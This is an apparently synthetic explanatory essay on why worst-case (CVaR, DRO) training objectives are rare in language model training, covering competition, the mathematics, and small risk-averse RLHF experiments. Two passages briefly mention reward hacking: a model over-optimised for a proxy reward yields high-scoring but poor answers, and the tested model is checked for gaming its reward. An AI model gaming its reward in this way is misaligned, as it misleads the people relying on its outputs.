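# Commercial competition and technical limits as explanations for the rarity of tail-risk objectives in language model training

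## Tail-risk objectives and the two explanations for their rarity

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through several stages of training, each with an objective, which is a formula that scores the model and determines how training adjusts it. Nearly all the objectives in use are risk-neutral, meaning that they reward a high average outcome regardless of how widely outcomes vary. A tail-risk objective scores the model by its worst outcomes, or by the groups it serves worst. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace one branch of this idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

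A tail-risk objective seems attractive wherever a few very bad outputs could do more harm than many good ones could make up for. Yet published training recipes for language models hardly ever include one. The competition explanation is that developers fall behind their rivals if a safety or robustness method causes any loss of measured performance or usefulness. The technical explanation is that tail-risk objectives do not yet deliver robustness at the scale of real training runs. If competition is the obstacle, rules that bind all developers could remove it. But if the methods do not work yet, the same rules would force developers to use them anyway, and funding research would do more good.

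### The stages of training

Pretraining runs the network over a very large body of text. The objective is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example requests and good answers to them. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that this stage uses the same cross-entropy loss.

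The next stage is preference tuning. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, which takes less compute, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer, often giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where the aim is to maximise the expected verifiable reward.

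*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, ran the later stages of training on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AI2. Its listed objectives are cross-entropy for continued pretraining, mean cross-entropy over the assistant's words for supervised tuning, direct preference optimisation for the preference data, and a policy gradient (a step towards higher average reward) for reinforcement learning. Each stage averages over a batch of examples, so a disastrous answer counts as one example among many.

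The evidence can only show that tail-risk objectives are rare in published recipes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the most complex recent models were released without full training details, and that large companies often keep leading research to themselves. A developer may publish a model's weights but nothing about the data and intermediate steps behind them, whereas a fully open release such as *Olmo 3* (2025) includes both. A closed developer could be using a tail-risk objective without anyone outside knowing.

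### The average and the tail

The standard RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt from the data set D, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised tuning. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a model optimized too hard for the proxy will produce answers that score well without being good. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

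The best-known tail-risk objective uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, set it beside the standard objective. They first fold the KL penalty into the reward, which gives a single score G for each answer, and then write

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z\le q_{\alpha}(Z)\big]$$

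where Y is a random answer from the model and q is the threshold that cuts off the worst fraction alpha. This fraction is the risk level. A smaller alpha looks further into the tail, and at alpha = 1 the tail is the whole distribution and the two objectives coincide.

The second formula takes the worst answers to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts, so a prompt that always goes wrong may barely affect the result if most others go well. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the tail over all prompts and answers together, so a few dangerous prompts can fill it. A developer worried about a small class of hazardous requests would want this pooled version, while one worried about occasional lapses on ordinary requests would want the second formula.

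Suppose that two models each produce ten equally likely outcomes, with higher scores for better ones.

| | Ten outcomes | Mean | CVaR, alpha = 0.5 | CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | CVaR, alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 6.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, −11 | 7 | 5 | −1 | −11 |

The models have the same mean score, but Model B has a far lower CVaR at alpha = 0.1, which counts only the single worst outcome. If Model B's developer improves the nine good answers from 9 to 10 without fixing the disastrous one, the model's mean rises to 7.9. Model B then beats Model A on the risk-neutral objective, although its CVaR stays at −11.

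Adding a separate safety limit does not by itself solve the problem, because the limit may also apply to an average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that when a method caps a model's expected harm, harmless answers can offset a rare and severely harmful one. They treat the mean and CVaR as two ways of weighting the same ranked outcomes, where the mean weights every rank equally and CVaR weights only the worst.

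Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from the data. The developer specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet and trains for the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

with θ the model's parameters and ℓ its loss on an example z. CVaR turns out to be a special case. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) writes it as the worst reweighting of m examples in which no example may have a weight above 1/(alpha × m). With ten outcomes and alpha = 0.1 that cap is 1, so the worst reweighting puts everything on the −11. At alpha = 0.2 the cap is one half, and the two worst outcomes share the weight.

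In group DRO, the set consists of mixtures of named groups of data, and the objective reduces to the average loss on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that must decide whether two sentences contradict each other. The network can learn to look for words such as "never", which works for most training pairs but fails on contradictions without such a word. Those contradictions form a natural group.

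In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs on which the current model fails and trains on those, instead of reweighting failures already in the sample. This matters a lot for very rare harms, because a failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost never appear in a batch of a thousand. No choice of alpha can give weight to an outcome that isn't in the sample.

### The case for each explanation

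The competition explanation can hold even if developers are careful, provided that buyers compare models on typical performance. Typical performance shows up in benchmark scores and in a week of ordinary use, while disasters are too rare to show up in either. A developer that gives up two points of average score for a lower risk of disaster therefore looks worse immediately and publicly, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Even a developer that believes in tail-risk training may wait for its rivals to move first. There is also a simple reason to expect some loss of average performance. Even perfect tail-risk training could at best match the average training reward of a model that maximizes that average, although performance on new data may differ.

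Developers have described this mechanism themselves. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, reports a general concern that alignment may impose a "tax" on performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, adds that any such tax may hinder the adoption of alignment methods because of the pressure to deploy the most capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. These statements come from people who know the pressure at first hand, and they make the competition explanation plausible, but they concern safety measures in general. None of them mentions a developer that tried a tail-risk objective, found that it worked, and dropped it under competitive pressure.

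If the technical explanation is right, a developer with no rivals would still train on averages. Part of the difficulty is that the gradient of CVaR comes only from the tail, so the other answers in a batch teach the model little. Early in training, the tail may also contain nothing worth imitating. Chaudhary and colleagues dealt with this by starting from a model they had already tuned on good examples and introducing risk aversion gradually.

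Large networks pose a further problem because they can fit their training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such a model has no loss on any training example, so it is already optimal for both the average and the worst group, and changing the objective changes little. On new photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both reached about 95% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO did better on the worst group only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Developers also have to limit how broad the set of distributions is, because a model trained on too broad a set guards against implausible cases and does worse on likely ones.

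The amount of computation required is a weaker argument. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) presents training methods for CVaR and a related DRO objective in which the number of gradient evaluations doesn't depend on the size of the data set or the number of parameters. But the proofs assume convex losses, which deep networks do not have, and the experiments used images. The work on language models is more relevant but small in scale. Chaudhary and colleagues used models no larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues ran their main comparisons on a model with 70 million. So there is no proof that the methods fail on large models, but developers don't yet have much reason to trust them.

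### What each explanation predicts

| Where to look | Competition explanation | Technical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments at growing scale | Gains in the tail persist, and so does a capability cost | Gains in the tail shrink, or training becomes unstable |
| Recipes from developers with nothing to sell | Tail-risk objectives appear more often than in commercial recipes | Tail-risk objectives are about as rare as elsewhere |
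| Cheap robust methods | Companies adopt them readily | Companies adopt the ones that work and ignore the rest |
| Costly robust methods | Companies leave them aside even when they work | Companies adopt them once they work, and bear the cost |
| Better-funded safety teams | More research, with little change in how companies train their products | Methods mature, and companies then use them |

The row on costly methods separates the explanations best. If companies refuse a demonstrably effective method because of its price, the technical explanation cannot account for the refusal. Cheap methods are less informative, since under both explanations companies would adopt a method that works and costs nothing. Some of the other predictions depend on additional assumptions. For example, a university or charity with nothing to sell may still want a good place on a public leaderboard, which would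 make the absence of tail-risk objectives from its training recipes weaker evidence for the technical explanation.

The two explanations can also be connected. A method may be immature because nobody with enough computing power had a reason to develop it. Lambert estimates that training language models takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and compute, and most of those who can spend that much are companies with products to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that capability improvements increasingly come from the stages after pretraining. In those stages, a tail-risk version of RLHF would have to compete for engineers and machines with work that makes money sooner. An experiment might then correctly show that CVaR training is unreliable today, while commercial incentives were the reason it stayed unreliable.

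The dependence also runs in the other direction, since a loss of capability may itself be a sign of an immature method or a small model. When Anthropic's researchers prompted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the smaller models did significantly worse on a test of capability than they had without the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. A prompt is a much lighter intervention than a new objective, so the result may not apply to training, but it is a reason not to assume that a loss measured on one small model is fixed.

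### Three rival explanations

Perhaps neither explanation is needed, because average-based training already shrinks the tail. Training that improves the average often improves the worst cases too, and Kuhn and colleagues note that several common regularisers, which developers use for other reasons, can be interpreted as protection against a worst case. In a partial test of this idea, Liu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at alpha = 0.9, which is close to averaging, and measured its worst 20% of answers. The score rose from −2.83 to 5.57 on a safety task and from −0.460 to −0.292 on a toxicity task. Training at alpha = 0.1 reached 8.48 and −0.105, so near-average training achieved roughly three quarters of the alpha = 0.1 gain on the safety task and a little under half on the toxicity task. On film reviews the worst answers seemed to get worse, from 0.52 to 0.29, though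 the variation between runs was as large as the drop. If these results hold more widely, average-based training achieves part of the improvement that a tail-risk objective can, but misses a good deal of it.

Another possibility is that filters outside the model prevent severe harms more cheaply than a changed objective would. Filters inspect requests or answers and block the dangerous ones, and a developer can add or change them without retraining the model. The *International AI Safety Report* records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing weapons. This is consistent with companies preferring to deal with severe harms at release, but it does not establish that safeguards are cheaper than a changed objective for the same reduction in harm.

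Finally, there is no agreed way to score a severe harm. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers chose verifiable rewards because a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in their training set. Harm can rarely be checked this way, and a reward of 1 or 0 cannot show how severe a harm is anyway, because a wrong sum and a deleted database would both score 0. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single risk level suits all uses, and they acknowledge that their scoring models are imperfect proxies for human judgement. Chittepu and colleagues contrast a medical service, which may tolerate almost no harmful output, with a general assistant, which may tolerate more.

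The ten outcomes suggest that this difficulty matters less for CVaR than one might think. If the disaster had scored −5 instead of −11, Model B's mean would have been 7.6, higher than Model A's. At alpha = 0.1, Model A has the higher CVaR as long as the disaster scores below 6. A developer would still need to recognise the disaster as the worst outcome, but could be quite wrong about how bad it was.

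## What the mathematics says about training on the worst cases

Tail-risk objectives have several mathematical difficulties that could help explain why they are rare in language model training. Each difficulty has at least a partial remedy, but some remedies have much larger drawbacks than others.

### How much of a batch counts

A developer who trains on rewards usually does so with a policy gradient. The model produces a batch of answers, a scorer rates them, and the update makes each answer more or less likely depending on its score. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) extended this procedure to CVaR. For a batch of B answers, the estimated gradient is

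$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[R_i\le \hat q_\alpha\big]\,\big(R_i-\hat q_\alpha\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here R_i is the score of answer y_i to prompt x_i, and q̂ is the score that cuts off the worst fraction alpha of the batch. The indicator is 1 for answers at or below that threshold and 0 for the rest. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. Answers in the tail score at or below the threshold, so their weight R_i − q̂ is zero or negative. The update makes these answers less likely in proportion to how far they score below the threshold, and answers above the threshold don't contribute to it directly.

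In a batch of B = 128 answers, the tail holds 26 answers when alpha = 0.2 and two when alpha = 0.01, rounding up. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that risk levels between 0.01 and 0.05 are common, and that CVaR training needs roughly 1/alpha times as many samples as risk-neutral training. The unused answers still take compute, because the model has to generate an answer before anyone can tell that it lies outside the tail.

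Discarding the good answers can do more damage than shrinking the batch. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. On the short path, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, in a fifth of episodes. The long path therefore has the higher CVaR, even though the short path scores better on average.

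The researchers trained an agent on the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these fell in the worst 5%, so training never used them. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and they all scored −32. Every R_i in the tail then equalled the threshold, so the gradient was zero.

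Greenberg and colleagues also prove that chance is unlikely to rescue the training. If a share β of episodes ties for the lowest score, and β is larger than alpha, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2B(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this probability is less than one in ten million over a million updates. Larger batches don't help, since they only estimate the uninformative tail more accurately.

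Language models tuned on a reward model are less likely to fall into this trap. A reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare, and after supervised tuning a language model already produces many decent answers. But these models still have the weaker problem that each update only discourages bad answers.

One remedy is a gradual risk schedule, which starts at alpha = 1 and lowers it to the target during training. In the maze, this exposed the optimiser to the long path, but the agent still learned the short one because most of its training had been close to risk-neutral. It learned the long path only when the researchers also oversampled episodes with costly guards. The combination also cut the CVaR of the costs by 28% in a driving simulation, where plain CVaR training had produced a worse CVaR than training on the average. The networks were tiny, with at most 32 units in the middle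 layer.

Oversampling dangerous episodes requires control over what makes them dangerous. A language model developer can choose the prompts but not the randomness in the model's answers, and has to know which prompts are hazardous. The gradual schedule that Chaudhary and colleagues used probably suits their tasks, where a polite or positive continuation is good both on average and in the worst cases. It may suit an agent less well if the habit that is best on average, such as acting without asking, occasionally causes a disaster.

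It is also possible to keep the whole batch. CVaR has an equivalent form,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{c}\Big\{\,c-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed c, maximising the expression in braces is the same as maximising the average of min(R, c). So the developer can cap every score at c and train on the average as usual, which is the method of *Return Capping* (2025). Good answers then count as successes, but a brilliant answer counts no more than an adequate one. However, the right cap is the alpha-quantile of the best possible model's scores, which nobody knows in advance. If the cap is too high, the method turns into ordinary averaging, and if it is too low, the model learns little because nearly all answers tie at the cap.

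Liu and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level. They prove that the procedure converges to a point that small changes cannot improve, though this may not be the best point overall. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, combine CVaR with a second objective that is based on the tail quantiles and can use every sample. They still describe sample inefficiency as a significant challenge for CVaR training. But these methods suggest that the wasted batch is a defect of the simplest estimator, not of the objective itself.

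### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Verifiable rewards create a harder problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. If failures make up at least a fraction alpha of the answers, the worst fraction alpha consists entirely of zeros and CVaR is 0. If failures are rarer than that, the tail contains all of them, a mass of 1 − p, and successes fill the remaining alpha − (1 − p). Dividing the successes by alpha gives

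$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big)$$

(With tied scores, one has to count only as many of the ties as fit into the fraction alpha. The equivalent form above does this automatically.)

At alpha = 0.1, a model with p = 0.80 has a CVaR of 0, and improving it to 0.89 would not change that. A model with p = 0.95 has a CVaR of 0.5. Above p = 0.90, each extra point of accuracy adds ten points of CVaR, because CVaR in that range is the ordinary average multiplied by ten and shifted by a constant. If the developer pools all questions, the objective is therefore either flat or equivalent to the average.

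Liu and colleagues take the tail separately for each question, and the resulting objective can ignore the question that the model answers worst, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Suppose that one question has p = 0.80 and another has p = 0.95. The mean of their CVaRs is 0.25. Raising the harder question to 0.85 leaves the mean unchanged, whereas raising the easier one to 1 doubles it to 0.50.

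Other functions of p do favour hard questions, and some common algorithms already come close to maximising them. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the simplest policy gradient maximises the average of p over questions. Sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones comes close to maximising the average of log p. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, comes close to maximising the average of arcsin √p. The table gives the slope of each function, which is the objective's gain per unit increase in p.

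| Objective for one question | p = 0.05 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (the average) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| log p | 20 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| arcsin √p | 2.29 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.29 |

A developer who wants to improve results on the questions a model handles worst could therefore use log p as the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this objective and compares it to the cross-entropy used in supervised learning. Published recipes are also not quite as risk-neutral as they look, since GRPO already gives some extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails. That extra weight depends on how difficult a question is for the model, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

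Bundling questions makes it possible to keep using CVaR. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add up the rewards for several questions, so that the score can take many values instead of two, and then train with extra weight on the low totals. They wanted to improve reasoning, not reduce harms. If a bundle has five independent questions with p = 0.80 each, the model gets an average of 2.35 answers right in the worst tenth of bundles. Raising p to 0.85 increases that average to 2.71. The same improvement on a single question leaves the CVaR at zero.

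Bundling assigns the same credit or blame to every answer in a bundle. A correct answer bundled with four wrong ones is treated as wrong, and averaging out such errors takes more samples. Bundling also changes what counts as the tail, from a very bad answer to an unlucky collection of answers.

Risk-neutral training has a milder version of the same weakness. Ren and colleagues point out that GRPO also gets no signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. This mostly affects questions the model almost never answers correctly, whereas CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is flat for any question with a success rate below 90%.

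### Failures too rare to sample

If one answer in a million is disastrous, about one batch of 1,024 answers in 977 would contain such an answer, and a run of a thousand updates would include about one. Even then, with alpha = 0.2, the tail would also contain some 204 answers that are merely poor. With alpha set to one in a million, it would take a million answers to put a single one in the tail. Yet a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand disastrous answers in that time.

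Recent work has made rare outputs easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues alter the internal activations of a model to obtain an unsafe version that is otherwise similar. They sample answers from the unsafe version π̃ and correct for the difference by importance sampling:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i\text{ is harmful}\big]\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_i\mid x)}$$

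If the unsafe version gives a failing answer a thousand times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling would have about a one in twenty chance of producing even one failure that rare in 500 attempts.

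This is progress, but one in 10,000 is still a hundred times more common than one in a million. Measuring a failure is also easier than training it away. The same correction can be applied to the CVaR gradient by weighting each sample. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would recover the efficiency that CVaR training loses. But the model changes with every training step, so the developer would have to keep updating the unsafe version too.

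The weights can also become extreme. Greenberg and colleagues kept theirs between 1/5 and 5 for stability. Under that rule, an answer whose correct weight is 1/1000 would count 200 times as much as it should. A developer might accept this bias for the sake of safety, but would then be training the model on a much more pessimistic distribution than it will encounter in use.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies a deeper limit of importance sampling. The altered distribution has to cover every region where failures occur, and constructing it usually requires the knowledge that the method is supposed to provide. Sampling from it also produces many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable for an agent acting on real systems.

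To forecast rare failures by extrapolation, an evaluator gives each test prompt a graded risk score, such as one based on the probability that the model reveals a password. The evaluator then fits a line to the highest few scores on a logarithmic scale and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment. These forecasts usually err toward overestimating the risk, but they underestimate it when the test set misses an entire type of failure that occurs in deployment.

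Schwarzer and Niekum then fine-tuned models to make their failures easier to forecast. The first version of the objective often made failures more predictable by making the models worse, so the researchers blocked any update that would raise a risk score. The revised method worked in two small demonstrations, a password game and a grid world, but tail risk can be predictable and still be large.

Adversarial training avoids the arithmetic because it searches for failing prompts, however rare they are in ordinary use. The developer has to repeat the search as the model changes, and the training covers only the kinds of failure that the search can find. For harms as rare as one in a million, adversarial training still seems a better use of computing power than CVaR on ordinary samples, which suggests that a sensible developer could ignore CVaR and still care about tail risk.

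### When the tail contains the scorer's mistakes

A low score can mean that an answer is bad or that the reward model has misjudged it, so selecting the lowest scores selects for both. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the standard deviation of quality, then error accounts for a fifth of the gap between the average score in the tail and the overall average. If the standard deviations are equal, error accounts for half the gap.

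Occasional gross misjudgements by the reward model are worse, especially when disastrous answers are rare. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, and that the reward model gives its lowest scores to all of these but also to one acceptable answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, the lowest-scored would include 100 disastrous ones and about 1,000 acceptable ones, so about 10 in 11 would be acceptable. Training on the worst cases would then mostly discourage harmless behaviour, and the model might become evasive or bland. If training used the average score instead, these mistakes would affect only about one answer in 1,000.

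Chaudhary and colleagues give some evidence that the problem can be small. Among the openings of film reviews in their test set, 1,822 received a sentiment score below −2.8, and only 16 of these, or 0.9%, came from reviews with a positive label. Some of those 16 scores were correct, because a favourable review can open with complaints. But sentiment is one of the easier things for a program to judge, and negative reviews are common, so this result is weak evidence of how well a scorer would recognise rare, dangerous advice.

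The opposite mistake, giving a harmful answer a good score, is harder to correct because the answer never enters the tail, whatever the choice of alpha. For answers that do enter the tail, a developer could ask people or a stronger model to check the scores. In a batch of 128 with alpha = 0.2, this would mean 26 checks, which is expensive if people do it at every update but much cheaper than checking the whole batch. Risk-neutral training also suffers from reward errors, which is one reason for the KL penalty, but it uses the whole batch rather than only the tail.

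### When the weights stop mattering

The most sweeping theoretical argument against tail-risk training comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. The alternative is any method that minimises a weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

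where the weight q of each training example may change at every step t. CVaR and group DRO on a fixed data set both belong to this class. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all such methods end at nearly the same model as ERM.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each update changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. Reweighting the examples changes the combination, but the total change from the starting parameters always stays in the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one change in that space fits every example perfectly. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same final parameters, although the weights affect the path and speed of training.

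Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. A linear model with 784 parameters converged to the same solution under ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO. They extend the proof to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the trained models' predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. A penalty on large parameter changes helps reweighting only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on photographs, in which group DRO helped only when something prevented a perfect fit.

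The assumptions are strong, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. The network must be linear or extremely wide, and training must continue until the loss is nearly zero. For wide networks, the weights on the training examples must also settle at values above zero. CVaR may violate this condition, because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. But in the linear case with squared loss, the conclusion holds whenever the training loss reaches zero, regardless of how the example weights behave.

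Pretraining does not meet these conditions. It uses most of its text once or a few times, usually with many more tokens than parameters. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because the same words can continue in many reasonable ways. Training has to trade off the fit to some texts against the fit to others, and the weights influence that trade-off. Zhai and colleagues do not discuss training of this kind, so the theorem gives no reason to think that reweighting either fails or succeeds there.

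Supervised fine-tuning can come much closer to a perfect fit. A model with billions of parameters may make several passes over a few thousand examples, and if it ends up reproducing them almost perfectly, the weights on the examples will probably matter little. With one or two passes, they may still matter. Training on human preferences is similar, since reward models and direct preference optimisation both learn from a fixed set of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers at every step, so there is no fixed set to fit. The argument applies there only in a weak form, which is that a model already earning the maximum reward on every training prompt has nothing more to gain from either objective.

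Early stopping, the obvious remedy, did not make reweighting methods significantly better than ERM in tests on real applications, according to Zhai and colleagues. They suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss so that smaller groups get a larger margin for error. Developers already pay for more data and better pretraining, both of which improve average performance. If they also improve performance in the tail, a developer has less reason to change the objective.

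### From a cost to a decision

Suppose that generating an answer and training on it each take one unit of compute. A risk-neutral batch of 128 answers then takes 256 units. To train on 128 answers from the worst 20% (alpha = 0.2), the developer must generate 640, for a total of 768 units, or three times as much. At alpha = 0.01, the total is about 50 times that of the risk-neutral batch. These figures are for the simplest estimator, and capping the scores could lower them.

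A developer might pay three times as much for one stage of training if that prevented serious harm, but might refuse even a 10% increase if it did not. The mathematics cannot show how much harm a given alpha prevents or how much it would lower average performance. Competition does not change the cost multiple, though a developer whose rivals spend the same money on capability would find it harder to accept.

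## Experiments with risk-averse fine-tuning

Three university groups have tuned language models for safety with objectives that target the worst answers instead of the average one. The tuned models mostly did better where ordinary tuning does badly, and the researchers measured only small losses in performance. However, few of their tests covered the abilities that customers pay for, so the true losses may be larger.

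### Keeping only the lowest scores

Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, changes one step of ordinary RLHF. In each update, the model answers 128 prompts, once each, and a reward model scores the answers. Instead of training on all 128 answers, Risk-Averse RLHF trains only on those with the lowest scores. It keeps the KL penalty.

The number of answers it keeps follows a schedule. If B is the batch size, i the current update, M the total number of updates and i₀ the length of a warm-up, the method keeps

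$$B_0(i)=\begin{cases} B & i\le i_0\\[2pt] \big\lceil B\cdot\max\big(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\big\rceil & i_0<i<\lceil\rho M\rceil\\[2pt] \lceil \alpha B\rceil & i\ge\lceil\rho M\rceil\end{cases}\qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0}$$

answers, where ρ sets how late in training the schedule reaches its target. On film reviews the researchers used 194 updates, a warm-up of 30, ρ = 0.95 and alpha = 0.4. The model therefore learned from full batches for 30 updates. The batch then shrank steadily until it reached 52 answers at update 185, so only the last ten updates ran at the stated risk level. Over the whole run, the model learned from about 73% of the answers it generated. This avoids much of the waste that makes tail gradients inefficient, but it also means that the training was milder than "alpha = 0.4" suggests.

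Unlike the simple CVaR gradient, the update uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard RLHF algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts each answer's score. Risk-Averse RLHF trains the critic on the selected answers too. The update can therefore make a low-scoring answer from the tail more likely if it scored better than the critic predicted, which gives the model some positive examples.

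Risk-Averse RLHF has only one answer to each prompt in a batch, so the lowest scores should come largely from prompts that invite a bad answer, such as a review that opens with abuse. In effect, the model trains more on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues instead sample 32 answers to each of eight prompts and take the tail separately for each prompt, so training draws equally on easy and hard prompts. They describe Risk-Averse RLHF as also targeting the tail within each prompt, but its selection step ranks answers to different prompts against each other.

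### Gains on hard prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues did most of their work on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the first task, the model received the opening of a film review and had to continue it so that a sentiment classifier would rate the result as positive. They drew 5,000 test prompts and reported the average score on the most negative ones, which the classifier had rated −2.5 or lower.

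On these prompts, untuned GPT-2 scored −2.61, and supervised tuning on positive reviews raised this only to −2.47. RLHF reached −1.16 and Risk-Averse RLHF −0.44. The last two scores are averages over three training runs each, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gap of 0.72 between them is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence from so few runs.

The results on toxicity are clearer. The model continued comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in one task and text from the web in the other. On the hard prompts, where a higher score means less toxic text, the risk-averse model scored 2.06 against 1.69 on the Wikipedia comments and 2.83 against 2.56 on the web text. These gaps are roughly ten and five times their standard errors, which is decent evidence that the method improves on ordinary RLHF for a small model and a common kind of harm.

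Unlike CVaR, though, these scores average over all the continuations of the worst prompts, so a rare terrible continuation could have little effect on them.

Film reviews are also an odd way to test safety. One test prompt was "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this continuation +0.69 and the RLHF model's continuation −1.50. A reader would probably say the risk-averse model's continuation contradicts the prompt. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from less coherent text, which the classifier does not penalise.

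The risk-averse model did not game the reward in the crudest ways. It wrote about as many words as the RLHF model, or more, and did not simply repeat a word like "great" to outweigh a hostile opening. The variety of its phrasing was also nearly unchanged.

### The price in fluency

Chaudhary and colleagues found one drawback, which is that the risk-averse model predicted human-written text less well than the model trained with ordinary RLHF. They measured this by perplexity on positive film reviews written by people, where a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity was 44.3 after RLHF and 47.4 after Risk-Averse RLHF, which means that the risk-averse model gave each token about 6.5% less probability on (geometric) average. The difference is about five standard errors, so on film reviews the evidence for this drawback is stronger than the evidence for the gain.

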